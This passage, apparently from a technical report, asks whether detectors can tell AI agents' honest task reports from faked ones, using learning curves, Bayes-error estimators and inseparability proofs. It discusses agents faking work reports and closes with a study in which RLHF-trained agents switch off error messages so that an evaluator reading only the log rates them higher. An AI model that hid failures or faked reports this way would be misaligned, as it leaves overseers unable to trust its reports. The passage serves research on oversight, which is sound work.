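Comparing published models is no substitute for such an experiment. Chen and colleagues list one Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters at an average of 77.5% and another with 27 billion at 73.8%. The smaller model is based on Meta's Llama and the larger on Google's Gemma, so the larger model's lower score may not be due to its size.

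Comparing model classes at a single data size can also mislead. Viering and Loog describe a study of logistic regression and decision trees on 36 datasets, in which the two error curves crossed on 15. Logistic regression did better with few labels, while the more flexible trees did better with many. An overseer who discards a flexible detector after trying it with 1,000 labels may therefore be discarding the one that would have performed best with 16,000.

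Even a linear classifier can need many labels if it has many inputs. Devroye and Lugosi quote a lower bound on the expected error of any learning method. For linear rules over 10,000 word counts, the bound implies that any method trained on 20,000 labels still has an expected error of at least about 9% on some distribution that a linear rule separates perfectly. This is a worst case, but it shows why shortening the word list can help when labels are scarce.

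### Scaling results from WorldPM

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, varied data and model size on a much larger scale. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked the loss on 12 test sets in three groups.

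- Adversarial tests contain answers with planted errors, or answers that are well written but incomplete or off the topic. Loss fell steadily with more data at every model size, approximately following a power law.
- Objective tests have checkable answers, for example in maths, coding and science. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, but grew worse on harder ones, including the science questions of GPQA. The largest model improved throughout.
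- Subjective tests record which answer a person or GPT-4 preferred. Loss soon levelled off or began to rise, whatever the model size.

With the middle model, more data made the detector worse on GPQA. The largest model's results show that the limit lay in the detector, but someone who had tested only the middle model could easily have blamed the answers.

The subjective results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict between what the models learned and what the raters wanted. With more training, the models relied less on length and formatting, while some raters still favoured long, heavily formatted answers. After a statistical correction for style, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of these tests, but more training data still did not help, and the researchers do not settle on a reason. Disagreement among raters also limits the score any detector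 can reach. The flat curves are therefore weak evidence that better and worse answers look alike.

The experiment also suggests that training a detector on a related task first can strengthen it when labels are scarce. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 human preference labels and tested it on pairs of maths answers. It scored 69.9% without the StackExchange training and 77.2% with it. With around 800,000 labels for fine-tuning, the benefit shrank to 3.6 points (79.4% against 83.0%). An overseer with a few thousand labelled agent reports could try training the detector on code reviews or bug reports first, although no result here shows that this would transfer.

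### Estimating where the error levels off

A plot of held-out error against the number of labels is called a learning curve, and researchers often use a formula to extend it beyond the data they have:

error(n) = floor + a·n^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, a is the size of the reducible error, and b is how fast that error shrinks as n grows. The same formula can describe how error changes with model size.

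Suppose a detector's error is 40% with 1,000 labels, 30% with 4,000 and 25% with 16,000. Any of these errors would refute the claim that no detector gets below 45%, but an overseer who needs an error below 10% still has to decide whether to collect more labels. The first fourfold increase in labels reduced the error by 10 points, and the second by half as much. In the formula, this halving continues, so further reductions of 2.5 points, 1.25 points and so on add up to another 5 points. The error therefore has a floor of 20%, and more labels alone would never bring it below 10%.

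The estimated floor is very sensitive to the last error. If that error were 24%, the reductions would be 10 and 6 points, each 0.6 times the one before, so the remaining reductions would add up to 9 points and the floor would be 15%. If it were 26%, the floor would be about 23%. On a test set of 1,000 cases, an error of 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the overseer can't distinguish these possibilities. Even 22.5%, less than two standard errors away, would be compatible with the other two measurements and would put the floor at zero.

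Uncertainty in the first two measurements adds to the error in the estimated floor. If each measurement used a separate test set, the overseer would need about 66,000 cases per set to estimate the floor with a standard error of one point. Using the same cases for all three measurements should reduce that number, because the three versions of the detector will tend to make the same mistakes.

The answer also depends on the formula. The curve floor + a·e^(−bn), in which error falls exponentially, fits the same three points exactly and gives a floor of 24.9%. At 64,000 labels it predicts 24.9% error, whereas the power law predicts 22.5%. A fourth measurement there, on a large test set, could help decide between them. Viering and Loog find that the power law with a floor fits well in many studies, but not in all. In one study of decision trees on 121 datasets, the exponential curve fitted best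 on 64 and the power law on 13.

Viering and Loog also discuss making curves more reliable by averaging over several random training sets at each size, retuning the detector every time, trying several formulas, and checking whether the curve predicts points left out of the fit. An overseer should also report a range for the floor. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) describes an earlier method that uses a fitted power law to decide when to stop, but doesn't estimate the uncertainty of the fit. Some curves don't fit any of the usual formulas because error rises with more data. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a large database of learning curves, finds such irregular behaviour more common than researchers had assumed, though putting the input features on a common scale can sometimes remove it.

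Even an exact floor may lie well above the Bayes error. Take an input x that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with a probability x of being bad. The best rule flags every case above one half and errs 25% of the time. The nearest-neighbour method instead copies the label of the most similar training case. Viering and Loog give its expected error after n labels:

1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

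After ten labels the error is already 34.4%, and no amount of data will bring it below 33.3%. A perfect fit to this curve would give a floor more than eight points above the Bayes error, because the floor depends on the method as well as the data.

### Why a plateau can mislead

Learning curves can be flat at the beginning as well as at the end. *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) describes an initial stretch in which a model with few examples does no better than guessing, followed by a power-law decline in error and then a plateau. An overseer's detector trained on a few hundred labels may still be in the initial stretch. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) observed the final plateau only in toy problems, not in any of the several large applications it examined.

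A very slow decline also looks flat. Viering and Loog report that the exponents b in that study ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, depending mainly on the field. At 0.35, halving the reducible error takes about seven times as many labels. At 0.07, it takes about 20,000 times as many, so nobody could tell the curve from a plateau over any range of labels an overseer is likely to collect.

Learning can also speed up suddenly. While Wang and colleagues were training their largest model on StackExchange answers, its loss dropped sharply after about 12.6 million examples. A curve fitted to the first 12 million would not have predicted the drop. Memorising repeated examples can't explain it, because they used each example only once. But this was a single event in a run that had already been improving, so it doesn't show that stalled detectors usually recover.

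Several detectors may level off together because they share a blind spot. Ten judges built on the same base model, or reading the same shortened input, provide little more evidence than one. The WorldPM models had a mild form of this problem, since models of every size relied too much on style early in training. At an early stage, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the better answer was longer but only 57% where it was shorter. More data and larger models reduced this bias, but a bias that comes from the shared input or training data might not shrink the same way. An overseer can look for a shared blind spot by checking whether detectors from different developers fail on the same cases.

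Wrong labels can hide further progress. If a random 10% of test labels are wrong, a detector with an apparent error of 20% has a true error of only 12.5%. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge that receives written criteria along with the answers. Its performance improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples but hardly at all between 3,000 and 20,000. The researchers believe the criteria made the task easy to learn, but a limit set by wrong labels would produce the same plateau. Checking a sample of the judge's apparent mistakes by hand would help to distinguish the two explanations.

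Without further assumptions, no finite learning curve can settle whether the detector is weak or the data inseparable. Devroye and Lugosi describe a theorem by Devroye showing that error can approach the Bayes error arbitrarily slowly. For any learning method and any rate of convergence, there is a fixed distribution on which the method does no better than that rate at infinitely many training-set sizes.

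### What repeated failure establishes

If every attempt fails, the overseer can make a statement such as this one:

We tried word-count classifiers, fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters, and reasoning judges, using only the final reports and up to 16,000 labels. None had a measured error below 25%.

With a test set of 1,000 cases, this measured error has a margin of nearly three percentage points either way. The statement is more informative if the overseer also reports the faintest planted signal each detector found, the judge's instructions, and the number of detectors tried. It applies only to the detectors tested by that date, and a stronger model could achieve a lower error a few months later.

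The verdict is still "undetermined", because the fitted floor, like the failures themselves, sets no lower limit on the Bayes error.

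## Estimating the lowest possible error

The Bayes error is a property of the data, so an overseer can try to estimate it directly, without finding the detector that reaches it. A good estimate could put a lower limit on the error of every possible detector, which failed detectors cannot do. Statisticians have developed two families of methods. One uses inputs with ordinary labels, such as reports marked honest or faked, and measures how much the two kinds overlap. The other ignores the inputs and uses soft labels, which give each case a probability of being bad.

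### The nearest-neighbour bound

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that the error of the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar training case, has a fixed relation to the Bayes error when training data are unlimited. The nearest neighbour of an input is then practically identical to it, so both cases have the same probability p of being bad. The method errs when one of them is bad and the other good, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This is never less than the smaller of p and 1 − p, and averaging over all inputs gives

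Bayes error ≤ nearest-neighbour error ≤ 2 × Bayes error × (1 − Bayes error)

Solving the right-hand side for the Bayes error turns it into a lower limit:

Bayes error ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2 × nearest-neighbour error)) / 2

Suppose the nearest-neighbour error approaches 32% as the data grow. Then 1 − 2 × 0.32 is 0.36, the square root of 0.36 is 0.6, and the lower limit is (1 − 0.6)/2, or 20%. The Bayes error therefore lies between 20% and 32%.

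Both ends of this range are possible. The Bayes error is 20% if the less likely label has a 20% chance on every input. It is 32% if both labels are equally likely on 64% of inputs and the label is certain on the rest, in which case a detector could judge 36% of the reports without error. The nearest-neighbour error is the same in both cases, although an overseer would treat them very differently.

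The three-form example shows how wide the range can be. The nearest neighbour of a report is another report of the same form, and the nearest-neighbour method errs on 46.5% of cases. The bound puts the Bayes error between 36.8% and 46.5%, and the true value is 40%.

The bound applies only to the error that the nearest-neighbour method approaches as training data grows. An overseer has to extrapolate this limit, which is as uncertain as estimating the floor of a learning curve. Using the error from a finite sample instead can give a badly wrong answer. In an earlier example, a report was inaccurate when its claim about a test run disagreed with the log, so two yes-or-no facts determined the label. Suppose we add 100 irrelevant yes-or-no facts to each report, each equally likely to be true or false, and measure similarity by the number of facts on which two reports agree. The irrelevant facts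 now largely determine which report is nearest. With 1,000 training cases, the method errs about 45% of the time, and the formula gives a lower bound of 34%. The true Bayes error is still zero, so the high error comes from the nearest-neighbour classifier, which is a weak detector here.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

For balanced classes, the Bayes error is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two class distributions. Another approach is therefore to use a divergence estimator, which estimates TV or a related measure of how far apart the distributions are.

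One method connects all the cases in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest possible total length, and counts the links that join a good case to a bad one. About half the links do so if the two distributions are identical and the classes are balanced, but hardly any do if the distributions are far apart. With unlimited data, the share of such links equals the limiting nearest-neighbour error, so this method gives the same bounds.

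Kernel density estimation places a small smooth bump on every case, adds up the bumps in each class to approximate that class's distribution, and calculates how much the two distributions overlap. The result depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

### How many labelled cases the estimators need

Wheat and colleagues tested these methods on synthetic data from four scenarios, for which they could calculate the true Bayes error. In the simplest scenario, each class forms one cluster of points, and in the hardest, the classes alternate like the rings of a target. They also varied the number of features (the measurements that describe each case). For every combination of scenario, feature count and sample size, they ran about 2,500 simulations, with Bayes errors from 1% to 49%. They wanted 95% of an estimator's errors to fall within a range less than 5 percentage points wide.

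Nearest neighbours were the most accurate method overall. The version that Wheat and colleagues used takes a vote among the k nearest cases, tries every odd k up to 199, and keeps the lowest error. It was not the best in every scenario, and no method met all their goals. Their guidelines for the number of cases rise quickly with the number of features:

| Features | Cases needed in each class |
|---|---|
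| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 |

These figures come from the hardest scenario. With several clusters in each class, nearest neighbours still met the target at eight features. At 12 features in the hardest scenario, the range was still almost 15 points even with 2,500 cases per class.

The standard form of kernel density estimation failed badly as the number of features grew. With ten features and 2,500 cases per class in the several-cluster scenario, its typical error was about 28 points even at its best setting. Always answering 25%, regardless of the data, would have given a typical error of only 14 points. The method made almost all the data look separable, because each case sits under its own bump and so seems to fit its own class unusually well. Wheat and colleagues designed a variant that leaves out a case's own bump when scoring that case, which had a typical error of about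 5 points in the same setting. Still, the variant was not the most accurate method in any scenario.

More data does not always correct such errors. Wheat and colleagues found that some estimators settle on a wrong value as the sample grows. An overseer who calculates a confidence interval by resampling the data could therefore get a narrow interval around the wrong number.

### What this means for text

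To apply these methods to agents' reports, overseers have to turn each report into numbers. They usually use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces for a piece of text. Embeddings commonly have hundreds or thousands of features, but Wheat and colleagues only tested data with no more than 30, so their results give no reason to trust a nearest-neighbour estimate on raw embeddings.

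Estimating the lowest possible error may be somewhat easier than an embedding's feature count suggests. Every feature in the simulations helped to separate the classes, whereas many features of an embedding are redundant or irrelevant to whether a report is honest. An overseer could compress the embedding to three or four features and collect 2,500 honest and 2,500 dishonest reports, which is expensive but feasible.

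However, compression discards information, which can raise the Bayes error but never lower it, so the Bayes error of four features is only an upper limit on that of the full text. The embedding has the same limitation, since it may omit a detail such as a wrong file name. An estimate of 10% on the compressed reports is therefore good evidence that the full reports are largely separable, but an estimate of 45% could arise just because the compression removed the details that distinguish them.

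All the estimators also assume that the cases come from one fixed distribution. This may not hold for a set of reports from both before and after a model update.

### Estimating from soft labels

Ishida and colleagues avoid the problem of high-dimensional inputs by not using the inputs. The Bayes error is the mean of min(p, 1 − p), so anyone who knows the true p for every case in a random sample can estimate it by averaging min(p, 1 − p) over the sample. The estimate's accuracy depends only on the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, it is within 2.1 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time, however long the inputs are.

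Nobody knows p, so Ishida and colleagues approximate it by collecting several labels for each case and taking the share that are "bad". The resulting estimate of the lowest possible error is too low on average. Suppose that p is 0.5 for an input and an overseer draws five labels for it. The labels will split three to two in 20 of the 32 possible outcomes, four to one in ten, and five to zero in two. The minority shares are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the average estimate is 0.31 rather than 0.5. With 50 labels the average rises to 0.44, and with a single label the estimate is always zero. For the three-form report, five labels per case would give an average estimate of 0.29 instead of 0.40.

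Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that the bias is never upward and calculate how large it can be. For an input with probability p and m labels, the average shortfall is at most the smaller of

p(1 − p) / (m × |2p − 1|)  and  √(π / 2m)

When p is near 0 or 1, the first expression is smaller, and doubling the number of labels halves it. When p is near one half, the second is smaller, and halving it takes four times as many labels. Soft labels therefore work best on data that are already easy to separate.

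The new bound is much tighter in Ushio and colleagues' example, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each. They calculate that the earlier bound allowed a bias of 0.557. The slightly different formula that Ishida and colleagues printed gives about 0.415. Neither is much use for a quantity that cannot exceed 0.5. The new bound is 0.00276, partly because an existing classifier errs on only 0.05% of the photographs, so the Bayes error must be tiny. With the same number of labels, an overseer whose best detector errs on 45% of cases would get a bound of nearly 0.18.

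Because the estimate is too low on average, it can give an overseer who suspects inseparability a lower limit on the Bayes error, which failed detectors cannot provide. A high value cannot be due to too few labels per case. If the average over many cases is 0.30, the Bayes error is at least about 0.30, apart from sampling error.

However, this method requires labels that overseers rarely have. Each label must be an independent draw of the truth for that input. For an agent's report, this means finding another report with the same text and checking whether the work it describes was honest. Five graders who read one report give five opinions about the same piece of work, and their labels may be circular if they see only what the detector sees. They might split three to two even when the report's wording, properly understood, shows whether the work was honest.

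Ishida and colleagues also give a correction that removes the bias completely. It requires knowing which label is more probable for every case, and anyone who knew that would already have the best possible detector.

### When the estimate exceeds a real classifier's error

The photographs in that example come from CIFAR-10, a standard test for image classifiers. Researchers can turn it into a two-class problem by asking whether each picture shows an animal or a vehicle. The CIFAR-10H dataset adds labels from about 50 people per picture. When Ishida and colleagues applied their method to these labels, the estimated Bayes error was higher than the test error of a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network. They found the same result with three other ways of dividing the pictures into two classes.

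No classifier can have a true error below the Bayes error, so either the estimate was too high or the network's measured error was too low. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had benefited from overlap between the training and test pictures. But on a fresh set of pictures, its error was still below the estimate, so overlap could not be the whole explanation.

The more likely cause was a difference in how people labelled the pictures. The creators of CIFAR-10 collected photographs by searching for words such as "frog" and then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. The people who labelled CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken versions and were less certain, so their soft labels described a harder task than the one the network was tested on. When Ishida and colleagues instead scored the network against labels sampled from CIFAR-10H, its error equalled or slightly exceeded the estimate.

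A similar mistake could easily occur in oversight, because graders who skim a long report or don't know the programming language will be more uncertain than the text warrants. In the CIFAR-10 case, an excellent classifier exposed the error. An overseer whose detectors have all failed has no such check and could miss an estimate that is far too high.

### Why a detector's own uncertainty is not evidence

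Many detectors produce a probability along with their verdict, but these probabilities may be unreliable as soft labels. If a reward model gives every report a score near 50%, the reports may be hard to tell apart, or the model may just be a weak detector.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their raw probabilities are unreliable. When Ishida and colleagues used a classifier's own probabilities in their formula, the result was too low in three of four synthetic tests. The usual remedy is calibration. A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the reports it rates as 70% likely to be faked really are faked.

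Even a perfectly calibrated detector can give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes that do not overlap, so the Bayes error is zero. A detector that outputs 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated, because half of the cases are bad, but the formula then gives an estimated Bayes error of 50%. The logistic regression that received both the claim about a test run and the log behaved exactly like this detector, although comparing the claim with the log would have classified every case correctly.

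A calibrated probability reflects what the detector has learned from the input, which may be much less than the input contains. If a calibrated detector gives a case a 30% chance of being bad (p = 0.3), its best verdict is "good", and it will be wrong on about 30% of such cases. Averaging min(p, 1 − p) over all cases therefore gives the detector's error rate, which is only another upper limit on the Bayes error. So a reward model's calibrated uncertainty is not evidence that the data are inseparable.

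### Isotonic calibration

Ushio and colleagues show that isotonic calibration can recover the Bayes error from distorted soft labels under an extra condition. The method needs a score and one true label for each case.

1. Sort the cases from the lowest score to the highest.
2. Replace the scores with probabilities that never decrease along this order and that fit the true labels as closely as possible, in terms of squared error.
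3. Average the smaller of p and 1 − p over the new probabilities.

For example, six reports might have true labels that, in order of score, are good, good, bad, good, bad, bad. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method gives each of them the average of their two labels, 0.5. The six probabilities of being bad are then 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the estimated Bayes error is (0.5 + 0.5)/6, or about 17%. The method would need many more cases to give a meaningful estimate for a real dataset.

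As the number of cases grows, the estimate converges on the Bayes error, provided that a case with a higher true p always has a higher original score. The scores themselves can be far from the true probabilities.

In Ushio and colleagues' synthetic experiments, isotonic calibration also worked when the scores put a few cases in the wrong order. The estimate was almost indistinguishable from the true value as long as fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were reversed and the scores had no other noise. With more reversed pairs, the estimate was worse.

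A weak detector doesn't meet this condition. In the three-form example, the right order is A, B, C, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.75. Suppose a detector treats admissions as suspect and ranks the forms in the opposite order. The probabilities now fall as the score rises, which the method does not allow. With enough data, it replaces all three with their average of 0.50. The estimated Bayes error is then 50%, although the data have not changed and the true value is still 40%.

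The six reports show why this happens. The best cut-off on their scores misclassifies one of the six, and the isotonic estimate is also one in six. In general, the estimate equals the detector's error at its best possible cut-off, measured on the same cases. With enough data, it matches the Bayes error only if some cut-off on the detector's scores makes as few errors as any detector could. Nobody can check this condition without knowing the Bayes error, and if no cut-off is that good, the data will look less separable than they are.

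The labels used for calibration also matter. Both teams applied their methods to papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using reviewers' average scores as soft labels and the final decisions as true labels. For 2017 to 2023, Ishida and colleagues estimated Bayes errors between 6.8% and 9.6%. Ushio and colleagues describe this quantity as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one. But the decision-makers see the scores before they decide, so the estimate measures how well scores predict decisions. It would be low even if reviewers and decision-makers shared misconceptions about what makes a good paper.

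### Testing an estimator with added noise

The true Bayes error of a real dataset is unknown, so an overseer can't check an estimate against it. In 2021, Renggli and colleagues proposed a partial solution called FeeBee, which changes the Bayes error by a known amount and tests whether the estimate changes to match.

The method replaces a share r of the labels with the results of coin tosses. A detector is wrong about half of the replaced labels whatever it does, and its error on the rest is unaffected. The new Bayes error is therefore

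r/2 + (1 − r) × original Bayes error

If the original Bayes error is 10% and the overseer replaces 40% of the labels, the new Bayes error is 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 26%. An estimator that gives 10% on the original data should give about 26% on the altered data. If it gives 15%, it is missing much of the added noise.

Since the original Bayes error is unknown, FeeBee uses a range from zero to E, the error of the best existing classifier. After the change, the estimate should lie between r/2 and r/2 + (1 − r)E. The test repeats this for many values of r and averages how far the estimates fall outside these bounds.

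Ushio and colleagues used FeeBee to compare calibration methods on six datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing, isotonic calibration fell outside the range by 0.24 percentage points on average. Beta calibration, which assumes the distortion follows a particular formula, fell outside it by 8.8 points. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, did about as well as isotonic calibration overall. Another method groups cases by score and uses the share of bad cases in each group. Its results depended strongly on the number of groups.

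FeeBee is much less informative for an overseer with a weak detector. If the best detector errs on 45% of cases, any estimate from zero to 45% passes on the original labels. With 40% of the labels replaced, the range is 20% to 47%. Even an estimator that just returns the detector's own error would always pass, because that error rises along the upper edge of the range. FeeBee can expose an estimator that responds wrongly to noise but can't distinguish a high Bayes error from a weak detector.

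### Why no estimator works for every distribution

Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) prove in *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation* that no method of estimating the Bayes error from labelled cases can guarantee a rate of convergence for every distribution, even though it estimates only one number rather than learning a rule that classifies every input. For any method and any error bound that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the method's expected error is at least as large as the bound at infinitely many sample sizes.

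The earlier example, in which a single coin toss fixed each input's label, shows why the Bayes error is hard to estimate. Suppose there are a trillion inputs instead of a million. The Bayes error is still zero. In a second version, a new coin toss decides the label each time an input appears, so the Bayes error is 50%. A sample of 1,000 cases from either version will almost certainly contain no input twice, and without repeats, samples from the two versions look the same. Any estimate based on such a sample is therefore at least 25 percentage points off for one of them.

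The theorem does not make estimation hopeless, because some methods do approach the Bayes error eventually on every distribution. But nobody can say in advance how much data "eventually" requires without assuming something about the distribution. The stronger the assumption, the faster the guaranteed improvement:

| Assumption | Guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to | Cases needed to halve it |
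|---|---|---|
| The true p is known for every case | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| The scores put cases in the order of their true p | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| p changes gradually over 4 features | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| p changes gradually over 30 features | n^(−1/32) | about 4 billion times as many |
| None | no guaranteed rate | unknown |

The two rows about gradual change use a standard guarantee for nearest-neighbour estimates of p. Actual performance is often better than guaranteed, but an overseer can't count on that.

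Assuming a particular shape for the distributions can help even more. In the simplest scenario of Wheat and colleagues, each class was a single round cluster, as a naive Bayes classifier assumes. With 30 features and 2,500 cases per class, 95% of the errors in that classifier's estimates fell within a range of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 14.7 for the best of the other methods. In the three scenarios with more complicated shapes, it was never the most accurate method.

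Ushio and colleagues point out that Noshad, Xu and Hero's estimator of the Bayes error requires the probability densities of both classes to stay above a known positive constant. If this holds wherever either kind of case can occur, any input could come from either good or bad behaviour, so the Bayes error cannot be zero. An overseer who wants to know whether two behaviours are perfectly separable therefore can't make that assumption.

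The assumption of gradual change is also doubtful for agents' reports. Adding the word "not" to "all tests pass" reverses the meaning but may barely move the embedding. An overseer can make the assumption more plausible by training a model to place honest and faked reports far apart, but a model that did this well would already be a strong detector.

The most reliable estimates come from inputs that repeat. If an overseer records only the form of 1,000 reports in the three-form example, about 500 will be form A, 300 form B and 200 form C. The share of faked reports within each form estimates p, and the Bayes error calculated from these shares would average 39.3%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. This average is close to the true 40%, and the method needs no assumption about smoothness or order. The estimate applies only to detectors that see only the form. A detector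 that reads the full text may find more evidence, but full texts almost never repeat.

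## Showing that two behaviours give the overseer the same input

Neither failed detectors nor estimates of the Bayes error prove inseparability without further assumptions, so a proof has to start from how the overseer's input is produced. For example, if a tool sends the same status message whether the work succeeded or failed, we know without training a classifier that the messages cannot distinguish the two outcomes. The argument must account for everything the detector receives, and it often covers only some of the cases.

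### Same input, same verdict

A detector computes its verdict from its input, so two cases with the same input get the same verdict. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of evaluation on this principle. It describes an observer by a partition, which divides all possible cases into cells. The observer can tell two cases apart exactly when they are in different cells. The paper's axiom is that an observer's behaviour depends on a case only through what the observer perceives of it.

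The observer must therefore give the same verdict on every case in a cell. Let P(s) be what the observer perceives in case s, and let g be any method of turning perceptions into verdicts. If s and s′ are in the same cell, then P(s) = P(s′), so g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)). The proof puts no restriction on g, so it covers larger models, longer training and detectors that nobody has built yet.

Mahran's example is a judge that marks worked solutions. The reasoning is either valid or flawed and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. A longer marking scheme can't split these cells if it is still based only on the answer. A judge that samples its verdicts at random may mark the same answer differently each time, but the random numbers don't depend on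 the reasoning, so they provide no evidence about it.

To prove that two behaviours are inseparable, an overseer has to show that every input is equally likely under both. Showing that they share cells is not enough, because a cell may be more common among bad cases than good ones, or the reverse. In the three-form example, every detector must treat all form C reports alike, but a faked report is still three times as likely as an honest one to take that form. Flawed reasoning probably leads to wrong answers more often than valid reasoning does, so a judge that knew the right answer could beat chance.

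The theory also applies to an observer that ignores some of the detail in its input. If a judge ignores a file name that would expose a false report, two different reports fall in the same cell of that judge's partition, but a better judge could separate them. Only identical inputs rule out every detector. Mahran's partitions treat two inputs as either distinct or the same, whereas a real model may partly distinguish them and score them slightly differently. He leaves open whether his results extend to such cases.

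*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to written reasoning. It covers detectors that edit a model's reasoning or prompt, record how its answer changes, and use the pattern to decide whether the reasoning really produced the answer. If a model that relies on its reasoning and a model that does not both respond identically to every available edit, all such detectors give them the same score. Neither a larger detector nor more results from the same edits would help. The theorem does not show that any two real models respond identically, and showing that is the difficult part of the argument.

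### When only some inputs coincide

Suppose that a share q of good cases and the same share of bad cases draw their inputs from one common distribution. The two overall distributions are then

good inputs = q × common part + (1 − q) × remaining good inputs

bad inputs = q × common part + (1 − q) × remaining bad inputs

The common part cancels when we subtract one from the other. The TV is therefore 1 − q times the TV between the remaining inputs, which is at most 1. Since the lowest balanced error is (1 − TV)/2, this gives

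lowest balanced error ≥ q/2

For example, a coding tool might show a standard "Task finished" message in 60% of honest cases and 60% of faked ones, and the agent's own words in the rest. No detector that sees only these messages can have a balanced error below 30%. The best detector reaches 30% if the agent's own words always reveal whether the case is honest or faked.

AUROC has a similar limit. A random good case and a random bad case both come from the common part with probability q², and any detector ranks such a pair correctly only half the time. The AUROC is therefore at most 1 − q²/2, which is 0.82 when q is 60%. A detector can have a fairly good AUROC even when no detector can judge a large share of the cases.

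If the common part makes up different shares of the good and bad cases, the smaller share determines the bound. The good and bad inputs in the common part may also be only nearly identical. If the total variation distance between their distributions is d, the lowest balanced error is at least q(1 − d)/2. With q at 60%, a d of 0.1 lowers the bound from 30% to 27%.

The bound is exact when q includes all the overlap. In the three-form example, the smaller of the two shares is 0.4 for form A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. They add up to 0.8, so the lowest balanced error is 40%, as before. An overseer usually knows of only part of the overlap and has to estimate its size. If 600 of 1,000 faked cases and at least as large a share of honest ones produced the standard message, q could plausibly be as low as 57%, which gives a bound of 28.5%. Proving the earlier claim that no detector has a balanced error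 below 45% requires q to be at least 90%.

### Designs that make the inputs identical

An experimenter can make two sets of inputs identical by saving the agent's report before chance decides whether it is true. Suppose an agent fixes a bug, its code passes a set of hidden tests, and it reports that the function works. A script saves the report and then tosses a coin. On heads it leaves the code alone, and on tails it replaces the code with a version that fails the tests, which makes the report false. Since the agent wrote the report before the toss, accurate and false reports have the same distribution, and their TV is 0.

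The coin toss is needed even if the agent writes its report before anyone runs the tests. The results then can't influence the report's wording, but the difficulty of the task affects both. An agent that mentions an awkward special case may be more likely to fail, so the report is still evidence about the results. The coin toss removes this link and makes each task equally common in both groups.

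The result applies only to the cases in the experiment, where the agent did honest work and the script made some of its reports false. An agent that faked its work might write differently, so the experiment cannot show that naturally occurring faked reports are inseparable from honest ones. The experiment can still be used to check the detector's whole set-up, because any detector that beats chance on these cases must be using information that has leaked into its input.

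For real reports, the overseer needs a known mechanism that makes the input independent of the behaviour. For example, the software might send a standard message after every run. A fault that happens after the agent has sent its report, such as a failed upload, may also work if it happens at random and not mainly on large or complicated changes.

Small details can break either kind of argument. Replacing the code takes time, so a timestamp added afterwards could reveal which reports are false. A log attached to the report may be longer when a test fails. File sizes and version identifiers often change with the code. If the replacement script crashes on difficult tasks and the experimenter discards those cases, the false reports will come from easier tasks than the accurate ones. Mohammad and colleagues also list length, language and formatting as possible shortcuts. If 10% of false reports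 contain a mark that accurate ones never have, the TV is at least 0.1.

In the coin-toss experiment, the script can check for leaks by producing both versions of every case and comparing the detector's two inputs character by character. If every pair matches, no detector can separate the two versions in that set. With real reports, the overseer can't produce both versions and has to search for leaks by training detectors on the metadata and the full input. Finding a leak refutes the claim that the two behaviours give the overseer the same input, but finding none supports it only weakly.

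### When the evaluator sees only a log

Two behaviours can also give the overseer the same input because the overseer sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system with a reward model fitted to people's choices.

In one example, an agent has to install two programs, and a human evaluator sees only the log. The agent can skip the second program, install it with normal logging, or install it with error messages switched off. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the agent may have skipped it, or the installation may have failed silently. The evaluator can't tell which happened, so they have to rely on their belief about how likely each is.

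The following values are invented. The last column is for an evaluator who sees no message and believes there is a 10% chance that the installation failed silently.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success message | 6 | 6 |
| Installation failed, normal logging | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, errors switched off | Nothing | −6 | −0.6 |
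| Agent skipped the installation | Nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

Suppose that half of all attempts succeed. Normal logging is then worth 1 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Switching off the errors is worth 0, but the evaluator values it at 2.7 (half of 6 minus half of 0.6), so training favours it. Normal logging looks better only when the evaluator puts the chance of a silent failure above two thirds. Lang and colleagues calculated such a threshold for their own version, and their simulated agents changed behaviour at the predicted point.

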